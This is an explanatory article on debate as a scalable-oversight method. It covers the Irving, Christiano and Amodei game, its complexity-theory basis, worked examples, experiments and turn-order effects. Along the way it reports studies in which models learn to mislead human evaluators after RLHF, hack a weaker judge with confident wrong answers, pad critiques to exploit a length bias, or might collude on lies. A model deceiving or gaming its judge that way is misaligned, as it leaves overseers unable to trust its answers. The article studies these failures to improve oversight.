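# Debate Between Language Models with Enforced Turns, as a Way to Oversee AI

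## What a debate between models is for, and how one is laid out

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) argue over the answer to a question, in a fixed order and within a length limit. A judge, either a person or another model (usually a weaker one), reads the exchange and decides which debater is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while at OpenAI, mainly as a way to train models. The debater that convinces the judge earns a reward, and they hoped that telling the truth would be the best way to win. Other researchers have since run debates between models not specially trained to debate, to see whether a judge who reads a debate decides better than one who does not.

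### When people cannot tell whether an answer is right

Much of a language model's training depends on people's opinions of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and developers then adjust the first model so that the second rates its outputs highly. This works as long as the people can recognise a good answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the training teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

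Irving and colleagues order tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can show a robot how to pick up a block, and the robot can imitate them. If an oddly jointed robot has to do a backflip, a person can't demonstrate the movement but can still see whether the robot succeeded. In other tasks, the answer has a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, so neither demonstrating nor judging is enough. This problem is usually called scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs.

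*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) gives direct evidence that training against a fallible judge goes wrong in this way. People had a few minutes (e.g. three to ten) to decide whether a model's answers to questions about long stories and programming problems were correct. After RLHF, the models were more convincing but no better at the tasks, and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the stories and 18.3% on the programs. Time pressure may account for some of this.

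A model acting as judge can be fooled even when haste is not the cause. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics with a smaller model as its only judge. The rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. In one example from late in training, the model took an unsound shortcut through a counting problem and stated the result very confidently, and the judge accepted it. This is judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. The researchers could detect it because they had the correct answers, which they had kept out of the training. A developer without those answers would have seen only the rising reward.

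Judges also mark correct answers wrong. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, set 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics and at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. The specialists then found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and in every one of those cases the corrected solution showed that the model had been right. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-examine apparent failures on three older sets of physics problems, and the physicists blamed the model in only four of 152 cases. The second result is weaker evidence of human error than it seems, because on two of the three sets most of the apparent failures came from grading software that did not recognise a correct formula in an unfamiliar form.

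*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) observes that in training, a judge does more harm by accepting a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one, because rejection only withholds a reward, while accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning earns one. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can improve the performance of models that answer questions about images without making their remaining errors any easier for people to spot.

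*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute with Irving among its authors, is about tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed and which have no clear criterion of success, unlike a physics problem whose numerical answer someone can eventually confirm. One example is deciding what a set of safety tests implies about how a model will behave in situations too dangerous to test. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human approval of work on such tasks does not indicate that the work is correct. They see better oversight as one of two ways forward, but they doubt that existing forms of debate can handle many pieces of evidence that share the same hidden errors.

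### Question, debaters, transcript, judge

Debate rests on the idea that a judge who cannot find a flaw in a model's answer without help may still recognise one when it is pointed out. A second, equally capable model provides that help. Its objections may be wrong, so the first model needs a chance to reply, and the second a chance to respond to that reply. Irving and colleagues arrive at debate by following this sequence of replies to its end.

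A debate starts with a question. In the most common form, each debater is given one of two rival answers to defend. In experiments, the researchers usually know which answer is right and assign the sides, so one debater must argue for the wrong one. In another form, proposer-critic debate, one model gives an answer and the other assesses it without offering a rival. The program that runs the debate, called the orchestrator, controls who may speak, what each debater sees and when the debate ends. It also keeps the transcript, the written record of everything the debaters have said to the judge.

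In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), each debate ran for three rounds, with one turn per debater in each round. At the start of a round, both debaters received nearly identical instructions containing the rules, the answer to defend and the transcript so far. Each could reason in a scratchpad hidden from the opponent and the judge, and then wrote an argument of at most 150 words. Both wrote at the same time, without seeing the other's argument for that round. In other experiments, the second debater replies to what the first has just said. After the third round, the judge read the transcript of at most 900 words and picked an answer.

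In some debates, the judge takes part throughout. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, the judge began by stating how likely each answer seemed, revised those probabilities after every round, could question the debaters, and chose when to end the debate.

### The holiday example

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with the question of where to go on holiday. They call the debaters Alice and Bob, and many later papers have kept those names.

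Alice opens by proposing Alaska. The judge learns little from this alone, because even if Alaska is a good choice, there may be a better one. Bob answers with Bali. Now the judge has two places to compare, which is much easier than searching the world for the best one. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob would win if the debate stopped here.

Alice replies that the traveller cannot go to Bali because their passport will not arrive in time. The judge had not thought of the passport, and now favours Alaska again. Bob then points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which removes both the objection to Bali and the reason for preferring Alaska.

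The judge might have felt certain of Bali after the second turn and equally certain of Alaska after the third, each time because the judge lacked one fact. Irving and colleagues therefore end the debate when one debater no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind and resigns, rather than when the judge feels ready to decide.

The judge never checks the two-week claim. If Bob had invented the service, Alice could win by saying so, which makes her silence some evidence that the claim is true. The strength of that evidence depends on how much Alice knows about passport offices and whether she could make the judge believe her over Bob.

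A conversation between friends would also mention that Bali has nicer beaches and that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer. A debate follows one line of argument, with each turn answering the one before it, which keeps it short enough for a person to read. This also makes it somewhat rigid. If Alice had used her second turn to switch to Hawaii, she should lose, even if Hawaii were the best destination, because she would not have rebutted Bob's answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues accept this because they have in mind fully trained debaters, who would have named the best destination at the start.

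### What a debate has to beat

A judge who answers 80% of questions correctly after reading debates might have done as well without them. Experimenters therefore test the same questions under at least one other condition, and two comparisons have become standard.

In direct judging, the judge sees only the question and the candidate answers before deciding. This measures what the judge already knew or could work out alone, including any answers that appeared in a model judge's training data. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, measure the same thing by asking each judge for an answer and a confidence level before showing the debate.

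Michael and colleagues introduced the other comparison, consultancy. One model, the consultant, argues for one answer. The judge can question it, but nobody argues against it. The researchers assigned the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, and they doubled its length limits so that a round would contain as much argument as a round of debate. They designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person faces a single persuasive source that may be wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that ordinary chatbot use has the same structure, since a person questions one model and then has to decide whether to accept what it says.

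A debate is worth running only if it does better than both direct judging and consultancy. Carro and colleagues give each debater three turns of up to 100 words, so each verdict requires six statements from a model and up to 600 words of reading. If direct judging does as well, that effort is wasted, and a debate can even do harm by persuading a judge to abandon a correct answer. If consultancy does as well, the judge has gained from hearing a capable model, but the opponent, which is what distinguishes debate from consultancy, has contributed nothing.

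Consultancy is the easier of the two to beat. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that a consultant who must argue for the wrong answer half of the time makes a weak baseline. They therefore also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would choose. On text-only questions where the judge and the consultant had the same information, the consultant chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 84%, against 50% when the researchers assign the sides. But that judge would also accept every wrong answer in the other 16%, which are the ones oversight is meant to catch. An average score can therefore make consultancy look better than it is, so it helps to know how judges did on the questions the stronger model got wrong.

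### Hiding a text, or choosing a weaker judge

To test debate, researchers need debaters who know more than the judge, and questions whose answers the researchers know. They arrange this in two main ways.

One way to lay out a debate is to hide a text from the judge. Michael and colleagues used questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, about science-fiction stories roughly 28,000 characters long. The debaters read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they chose to quote. The software marked real quotations as verbatim, so debaters could choose misleading passages but could not pass off invented ones as real. The judge saw at most 1.8% of an average story in each round. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge was of little use to the judge, who began 91% of the debates by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

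The hidden-text setting makes it easy to measure the effect of debate, because direct judging starts close to chance and any improvement must come from what the debaters said. It also resembles a real situation that Irving and colleagues foresaw, in which the material is too long for a person to read and the debaters reveal only the parts that matter. Its weakness is that the judge lacks only the document. Anyone who could read the story would not need the debate, so a good result may show that debaters are useful for finding passages, but not whether they can help a judge follow reasoning that is too hard for the judge.

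The alternative is to show everybody the same material and use a less able judge. Elasky and colleagues let the judge see both the task and the proposed answer, and paired stronger debaters with weaker judges. The gap in ability varied widely. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5% on its own, while the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. In one programming pair, the debater solved 73.7% and the judge 65.2%. Researchers using human judges can create a similar gap by recruiting people with no expertise in the subject, as Carro and colleagues did.

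This design is closer to the situation that worries people about future systems, but it makes debate harder to assess. A judge nearly as able as the debaters will often be right without help, so debate has little room to improve its accuracy, while a very weak judge may be unable to follow the arguments. Studies using the two designs can easily lead to different conclusions about debate, and a result from one does not apply to the other without further evidence.

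### Debate before a judge and discussion among models

A larger body of research uses "debate" differently, to mean a method for getting a better answer from a group of models. In this method, called multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers, criticise and revise them over some rounds, and settle on a common answer, most often by a vote. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 such studies and found no generally accepted definition of the term. The review itself required two or more AI agents that can put forward opposing arguments over several rounds while working together on one task.

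Researchers in that field typically ask whether discussion adds anything to a vote. *Debate or Vote* (2025) concludes that it mostly does not. Across seven benchmarks, a single copy of the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 72.1% correct, while a majority vote among several models, with no discussion, reached 76.9%. Voting alone accounted for most of the gains that others had credited to debate.

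That result should not count against debate before a judge. A vote needs voters who can each attempt the question, and its outcome is whatever most of them believe. If the models share an error, or have all learned the same way of pleasing an evaluator, the vote will confirm it. In oversight, the judge cannot reliably answer the question and has reason to distrust those who can. The important measure is how often that judge is right, which is why Kenton and colleagues, in their 2024 study, measured the accuracy of judges weaker than the debaters.

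The two are easy to confuse because their software is nearly the same. In both, a program prompts several models in turn, passes statements between them and stores a transcript. Some multi-agent systems even include a judge. Motger and colleagues quote a definition in which a judge manages the exchange to obtain a final solution, and such a judge may well be as capable as the models it manages.

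## The debate game of Irving, Christiano and Amodei

Irving and colleagues set out debate as a game in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. Each debater tries to make its own chance of winning as high as possible, and one debater's win is the other's loss.

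The last rule makes the game zero-sum, so one debater can win more often only if the other wins less often. If Alice wins 70% of her debates against Bob, Bob wins 30%. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge should choose whoever said "the most useful true thing". Without the word "useful", a debater could win with a remark that was true but irrelevant.

After training on this game, a model can answer a question and stop at step 2, because a model that has learned to win should open with an answer it can defend. One debate can cover even a very long answer. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving gave the example of two debaters who each write a book and then debate which book is better. If one has buried a malicious argument in the middle of 300 pages, the other only has to point to that passage.

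Irving also said that the game grew out of his thinking about training a model to explain its answers. People might not understand the explanations, so another model would have to explain those, and so on without end. After the program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Irving realised that if the first explainer looked for flaws in an answer, and the next looked for flaws in those flaws, the chain became a two-player zero-sum game, a kind of problem at which machine learning had just been very successful. As in Go, one model can play both sides, which keeps the debaters equally strong. If Alice were much stronger, she might tell lies that Bob could not refute.

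### Harder to lie than to refute a lie

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium, where neither debater could gain by changing only its own strategy. They also hope that ordinary training methods can find such an equilibrium, and that the resulting models will be about as capable as models trained with no safety measures. They treat the central claim as one to test in each setting, and in the interview Irving called the method's assumptions "large".

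The main reason to believe the claim is that a lie has to fit with everything else the judge can find out. OpenAI staff tried the game informally, with people in all the roles. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge could not see, and each could reveal one pixel during the debate. Suppose Alice truthfully says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, has to explain the green, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie, and this continues until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. The one-pixel limit restricts the debaters less than it seems, because if Alice invented a colour, Bob could expose her by revealing that pixel, and the judge can take his failure to do so as an admission that the colour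 is right.

In OpenAI's announcement of the method, Irving and colleagues report that the honest player tended to win. Making up a detailed lie is hard, so they usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the dishonest player. Some of that difficulty may be specific to people, and a model that could invent consistent details instantly would be harder to catch.

In the 2018 game, unlike in many later experiments, the debaters choose which answer to defend, because Irving and colleagues did not want to reward a model specifically for fooling people. If both debaters think the best destination is Alaska, both can say so and compete to give the judge the most useful information about it. A debater may also say that the question is too hard to answer, but must then defend that position, since otherwise a debater could end any debate by claiming not to know.

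The rules also differ from those of competitive debating between people, where debaters lose marks for leaving any of their opponent's arguments unanswered. A debater in this game needs to show only that one of the opponent's points is wrong, so it can attack the weakest one and ignore the rest.

This rule is hard for the judge to follow. If Bob makes one moving argument and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one is misleading, the judge may still want to side with Bob. The rule also works poorly for some arguments, such as those that combine many pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the debater has overstated it. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, so this suggestion would need testing.

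### Why the debaters alternate

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to show how much a limited judge could learn from a debate. They replace the human judge with a computer program, H, which outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

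With no debaters, H answers the question q by itself, giving H(q). The yes-or-no questions that such a program can answer form the class P.

Now let Alice make one statement, x₀, in support of "yes". The answer is yes if there is a statement x₀ such that H(q, x₀) = 1. This gives the class NP, the questions for which a "yes" has a proof that is quick to check, even if it is hard to find. For example, a completed sudoku proves that the puzzle has a solution. Irving and colleagues compare P to training a model on correct answers that people supply, and NP to training it on people's judgments of its own answers.

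Next, Bob replies with x₁, trying to make H output 0. The answer is now yes if there is a statement x₀ such that for every reply x₁, H(q, x₀, x₁) = 1. There are far too many possible replies for H to check, but a perfect Bob will find one that defeats Alice's statement if any exists, so H only has to judge the reply he makes. The debaters have to alternate because if Alice made both statements, she could join them into one, and the question would still be in NP.

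Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every":

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

Here ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". A fixed number of turns reaches a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers generally believe that these classes get larger as turns are added, but nobody has proved even that PSPACE is larger than P. One question in PSPACE is who would win a game of Go, with a limit on the number of moves, if both sides played perfectly. The tree of possible games is enormous, but two perfect players can answer this by playing one game, and the judge only has to check the rules and count the score.

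Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, trace the idea of powerful provers convincing a fast judge to 1981 work on alternating Turing machines. A single untrusted prover is also enough for PSPACE if the judge can ask it unpredictable questions. However, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that this result needs a mathematically exact task and fails when the computation has to consult human judgment as a black box. They show that competing provers can still make such computations checkable. The theoretical case for a second debater is therefore strongest on questions of human judgment, which debate is meant to address.

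### Counting the primes up to 100

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the problem of counting prime numbers. Checking whether one number is prime is easy, but counting all the primes in a very large range takes far more work than the judge can do. A small range is enough to show how a debate lets the judge avoid that work.

There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice says there are 26. She must then say how many there are in each half of the range, and her two figures have to add up to 26, or the judge will see the mistake at once. So at least one of the figures is false. Bob picks a false one, Alice has to split that half in the same way, and they continue.

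| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 25 | 26 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 10 | 11 | 7 in 51–75, 4 in 76–100 | 51–75 |
| 51–75 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 51–63, 3 in 64–75 | 51–63 |
| 51–63 | 3 | 4 | 2 in 51–57, 2 in 58–63 | 51–57 |
| 51–57 | 1 | 2 | 2 in 51–54, 0 in 55–57 | 51–54 |
| 51–54 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 51–52, 1 in 53–54 | 51–52 |
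| 51–52 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 51, 0 in 52 | 51 |

After seven halvings, Alice is claiming that 51 is prime. The judge finds that 51 is 3 × 17, so Bob wins. Alice could have put the false prime elsewhere, but she could not have avoided it. If she had said 25 at the start and given true counts throughout, Bob would have lost whichever halves he chose.

The judge has done seven additions and checked one number. Doubling the range adds just one halving, so the debate would need about 330 halvings to cover all numbers of up to 100 digits. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to check a long simulation. Alice states the result at the end and at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains the error, and they narrow the dispute to a single step.

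The debaters have a much harder job than the judge. Bob has to know the true counts to choose the right half each time. The fastest exact method that Irving and colleagues cite takes time that grows roughly with the square root of the range, so no real computer could do it for 100-digit numbers.

### Why it is only an analogy

The theorem assumes optimal play, meaning that Alice finds a winning statement whenever there is one and Bob never misses a refutation. It also assumes a judge that makes no mistakes. And it guarantees only that each problem in PSPACE has some fast judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. A developer who relies on human judges can instruct and select them, but cannot design a judge to suit each problem.

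For reasons like these, Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only", and do not expect practical models to solve everything in PSPACE. They argue that, in principle, what a developer can train a model to do could be limited by the model's capability and how well the training works, rather than by what the supervisor can check. Later work has tried to make the assumptions more realistic. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras reduce the computation an honest debater needs. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with ideal debaters, the judge needs to read only a tiny part of a transcript.

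Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, make the more basic objection that a model may not be able to learn a winning strategy even if one exists. They also think an AI system's main advantage over people is more likely to be facts it has learned about the world than the computing power the theory assumes. They treat debate as a learning problem, in which the debaters have to learn from the judge's verdicts how it decides, and construct cases where opposed debaters never learn the right answers but cooperating ones do after a few mistakes.

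They also find that wrong verdicts can cause a disproportionate number of mistakes. They describe problems on which the best learner makes at most *d* mistakes if the judge is always right. If *k* of the verdicts are wrong, every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to *d* times *k*. By contrast, a learner trained on labelled answers can bring its error rate down towards the share of labels that are wrong. These problems are worst cases, and the effect may be smaller in practical tasks. But they show that a theorem that assumes an infallible judge may not hold, even approximately, for a judge who is nearly always right.

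### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The only experiment with trained systems in the 2018 paper used images instead of language, because the language models of the time could not hold a useful debate. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image, but the judge saw only the pixels they revealed.

The judge was a neural network, trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time with six such pixels and 48.2% of the time with four. In a debate, the honest player argued for the true digit and the liar for another. The players took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time, six or four in total, and could not lie about what a pixel looked like. The judge then scored each digit, and the player whose digit scored higher won.

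In one game the image was a 5, and Alice claimed it was a 6. She revealed pixels along the curve at the bottom, which the two digits share. Bob revealed pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none, and the judge correctly chose 5.

Irving and colleagues chose the debaters' moves by Monte Carlo tree search instead of training the debaters. This method plays out many continuations and favours the moves that turn out best. For every move, the program tried 10,000 continuations and consulted the judge at the end of each. The debaters could therefore test each move on the actual judge before making it, as if they had trained against that judge perfectly.

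In the main version, the liar had to name a false digit before the first pixel was revealed. Irving and colleagues ran this for all nine false digits and gave the liar the win if any of them succeeded. In the other version, the liar did not have to name a digit, and won if the judge gave any wrong digit the highest score.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Honest player wins, liar not committed | Honest player wins, liar committed |
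|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The debate figures average games where the honest player moved first with games where the liar did, because moving second was an advantage.

The version without commitment is closer to a like-for-like comparison with random pixels than the headline rise from 59.4% to 88.9%, because in both the true digit has to beat all nine others on a single set of pixels. In that version, debate adds 15 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. When the liar commits, the honest player knows which false digit to rule out and can choose pixels that do so. Much of the headline improvement therefore comes from making the liar commit to one digit. Irving and colleagues consider the version with commitment more faithful to their game, since debaters in that game state their answers at the start and lose if they switch.

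Irving and colleagues suggest that the honest player's advantage arises because an image usually contains more pixels that are convincing evidence for the truth than for any particular lie. But some lies were much easier than others, especially passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. This may be because the players could reveal only non-black pixels. The best evidence that a digit is not an 8 is a black spot where an 8 would have a line, and the rules did not let the honest player show one.

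The experiment shows that adversarial evidence can be better than random evidence, even when a liar supplies half of it. It gives little evidence about debates in language, where statements can be false and the judge has to follow reasoning.

### When the truth can lose

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turn the pixel game into a general model and ask when the best strategy is to give the true answer. A world in this model is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and each question is about a quantity that depends on them. The debaters know every feature's value. Each gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing one feature at a time. Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters never lie about a feature, because the opponent would point out the lie and the judge could check it.

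The judge starts with accurate expectations about which worlds are likely and updates them correctly, but has the patience for only N rounds, or 2N features in all. If the judge's final estimate is *b* and the debaters answered *a*₁ and *a*₂, the first debater receives |*b* − *a*₂| − |*b* − *a*₁|, and the second receives the negative of that. With a final estimate of 0.7 and answers of 0.8 and 0.4, the first debater gains 0.2 and the second loses 0.2. The debaters are therefore trying to match the judge's final estimate, and whether that estimate is also the truth depends on the question.

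If the answer depends on no more than N features, the debate reaches the correct answer, because an honest debater has N turns and can reveal everything relevant, whatever the opponent does. If the answer depends on even one more feature, Kovařík and Carey show that the result can be as wrong as possible in the worst case.

One of their examples is a question about whether several things are all true. Suppose a machine is safe only if ten parts are sound, and the judge initially thinks each part is equally likely to be sound or faulty. All ten are in fact sound, and the debate lasts five rounds. Neither debater says anything false. The honest debater shows that five of the parts are sound, while the other spends every turn on irrelevant features. Five parts are still unknown at the end, so the judge puts the chance that all ten are sound at (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. Since debaters win by matching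 the judge's final belief, both do best to answer 3%, although the correct answer is 100%.

In other examples, a dishonest debater uses up the honest debater's turns with objections that take longer to answer than to make, or the judge's opinion swings back and forth until the last turn.

Debate does better when each argument is independent evidence for or against a conclusion, like the pros and cons of a car. The strengths of the arguments then add up on a logarithmic scale of odds. Each debater reveals the strongest evidence for one side, so the judge's final log odds are the initial log odds plus the strengths of the best N arguments in favour, minus those of the best N against. The judge's error is only as large as the imbalance in the evidence left out, so even a short debate can come close to the truth.

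The model leaves out general claims, which would shorten the debate in the example of the ten parts. The honest debater could say that all ten parts are sound and challenge the other to name a faulty one. The other would have to name a part, the judge would check it, and the debate would end after one round. Alice's counts in the prime-counting game work the same way, since each one summarizes a whole range and commits her to something Bob can test. Kovařík and Carey think that general claims, and holding debaters to them, are probably critical to the success of debate. Without such claims, debaters can only reveal features one by one, and the judge may run out of patience before they finish.

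Their judge is also unusually good, since its expectations are accurate and it updates them without error. But it naively treats the evidence as if nobody had selected it to persuade, while a more suspicious judge might have wondered why one debater never mentioned the machine's parts.

### Training models to be convincing

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that training a very capable model to be as convincing as possible sounds much like training it to deceive. They admit that it is not intuitively clear that such training is safe.

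They reply that the obvious remedies seem to make things worse. One such remedy is to reward both debaters whenever both are honest. But the developer has no independent test of honesty, which is why the debate is needed, so the debaters could earn the shared reward by agreeing on a consistent set of lies. With a zero-sum payoff, Bob gains by exposing Alice's lies, so he has no reason to help hide them. Kovařík and Carey likewise warn that debaters may collude if the game is not zero-sum.

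Irving and colleagues add that the problem is not unique to debate, since models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning already learn to fool whatever scores them. They also recommend short statements, arguing that one sentence is unlikely to be enough to manipulate someone, and that the opponent would have time to point out an attempt spread over several.

This is a good argument for keeping the debaters opposed, but it doesn't show that the result is safe. Bob's incentive to expose a lie helps only if he can find the lie and make the judge see it, so the argument still depends on the central claim. If it is easier to convince the judge of some false statements than to refute them, the same training will teach the debaters to find those statements.

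Kenton and colleagues saw both outcomes in their 2026 study of models trained on mathematics. When critiques had a length limit, training by debate reduced judge hacking compared with training on the judge's opinion alone. In early runs without the limit, the critic learned to write longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length.

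## Turn order: alternating, simultaneous, or run twice with the order reversed

When debaters alternate turns, speaking first or last may help one of them win for reasons unrelated to the answer. An order effect is a change in the verdict caused by who speaks or appears first. Researchers can try to remove it by having both debaters write at the same time, or by running each debate twice with the order reversed. Both methods have drawbacks, and studies so far have found conflicting results about which speaker has the advantage.

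### What each debater sees

Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared the two usual rules for turn order. In a sequential debate, the second speaker in a round has already seen the first speaker's statement. In a simultaneous debate, both debaters see only the earlier rounds when they write. The table shows which statements each debater can read before writing in a three-round debate. Both can also read the question and the two answers. A1 is Alice's statement in round 1, B1 is Bob's, and so on.

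| Next to write | Sequential debate | Simultaneous debate |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, round 1 | nothing | nothing |
| Bob, round 1 | A1 | nothing |
| Alice, round 2 | A1, B1 | A1, B1 |
| Bob, round 2 | A1, B1, A2 | A1, B1 |
| Alice, round 3 | A1, B1, A2, B2 | A1, B1, A2, B2 |
| Bob, round 3 | A1, B1, A2, B2, A3 | A1, B1, A2, B2 |

Before each turn, Alice sees the same statements whether the debate is sequential or simultaneous, but Bob sees one more statement if it is sequential.

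Turn order also affects how long a line of argument can be. In a sequential debate, one line can run through all six statements, each answering the last. In a simultaneous debate, the judge reads just as much, but the longest line has only three statements. For example, Bob answers A1 in B2, and Alice answers B2 in A3. Another line runs from B1 through A2 to B3. In the complexity argument, debate becomes more powerful as the number of alternations grows, so simultaneous debate may be worse for questions that need a long exchange.

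### The last word

Experiments usually stop a debate after a fixed number of turns rather than when one debater resigns, so at least one statement goes unanswered. In the sequential debate above, that statement is B3. Kenton and colleagues point out that Bob can rebut Alice's final argument, but she cannot rebut his. He could also save a false claim for the end, when she can no longer expose it.

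A simultaneous debate treats the debaters equally, but it leaves both A3 and B3 unanswered, so the judge has two unchecked statements instead of one.

Banning new evidence from the closing rebuttals can make the last word less valuable. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had models debate who was guilty in short detective stories. In the closing rebuttals, the debaters could reinterpret evidence that one of them had already presented, but could not introduce any more. Under this rule, Bob can still misdescribe an old clue at the end.

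Irving and colleagues suggest detecting the problem by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If the judge still switches sides after each new statement at the end of the debate, the debate is not working, and the verdict depends on where it stopped.

Speaking first could also be an advantage, since the first speaker can shape how the judge understands the question. Irving and colleagues note that if a debater starts to win every time it goes first, this may be an early sign that it is learning to manipulate the judge. That gives developers a reason to record wins by speaking order during training, even if they expect the effect of speaking order to be small.

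### Copying a winning strategy

In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the players did better when they moved second. Irving and colleagues argue that this should be so because a player with a winning strategy for moving first can also use it when moving second, by ignoring the opponent's latest move each time.

Suppose the honest player has a plan that always wins the six-pixel game when the honest player moves first. The plan names an opening pixel and then a reply to whatever the liar reveals. Now let the liar move first:

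1. The liar reveals a pixel. The honest player ignores it and reveals the plan's opening pixel.
2. The liar reveals a second pixel. The honest player ignores that one and makes the planned reply to the liar's first.
3. The liar reveals a third pixel. The honest player makes the planned reply to the liar's first two.

The honest player is always one move behind but has all the information the plan requires. The liar's third pixel replaces the final move that the plan could already withstand. The judge ends up with the kind of pixel set that the plan guarantees will win.

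The results fit the argument and show how much the advantage depends on whether the liar has to name a false digit at the start.

| Pixels revealed | Liar names a digit first | Honest player wins when moving first | Honest player wins when moving second | Gain from moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | no | 51.0% | 68.4% | 17.4 points |
| 6 | no | 67.4% | 81.5% | 14.1 points |
| 4 | yes | 83.8% | 86.7% | 2.9 points |
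| 6 | yes | 87.4% | 90.4% | 3.0 points |

A liar who has not named a digit can wait and claim whichever one the revealed pixels resemble, which is much easier with the last move. The order matters far less when the liar has to commit to a digit in advance. Most language experiments also fix both answers in advance, so they may already avoid most of this effect.

The copying argument does not carry over directly to language. It works for pixels because the judge sees only the final collection, so a pixel counts the same no matter when a player reveals it. In a language debate, a statement's effect depends on what came before it. If Bob copied a first speaker's strategy, he would keep ignoring Alice's latest point and answering the one before. A judge could reasonably take this for evasion, and Bob would leave her final argument unanswered despite having the last word. The judge also reads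 the statements in order and may give extra weight to the first or last.

Part of the argument still holds. The second speaker has more information, which a perfect debater could always ignore, so such a debater would lose nothing by going second if the judge paid no attention to order. But real judges may be influenced by order, so researchers have to measure whether the second speaker has an advantage in debates conducted in language.

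### Three remedies and what they cost

Irving and colleagues expected that an advantage for either place would be measurable, and they proposed three remedies.

**Simultaneous moves.** If both debaters write at once, neither gains an advantage from the turn order. However, Irving and colleagues warn that the result may be noisier or harder for models to learn. Players who alternate can see every earlier move and work out a best reply, while players who move at the same time have to guess what the other will do. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, no single move is best, and the only safe strategy is to choose at random. A debater might similarly have to guess which objection the opponent will raise, and could spend its turn answering one that never comes.

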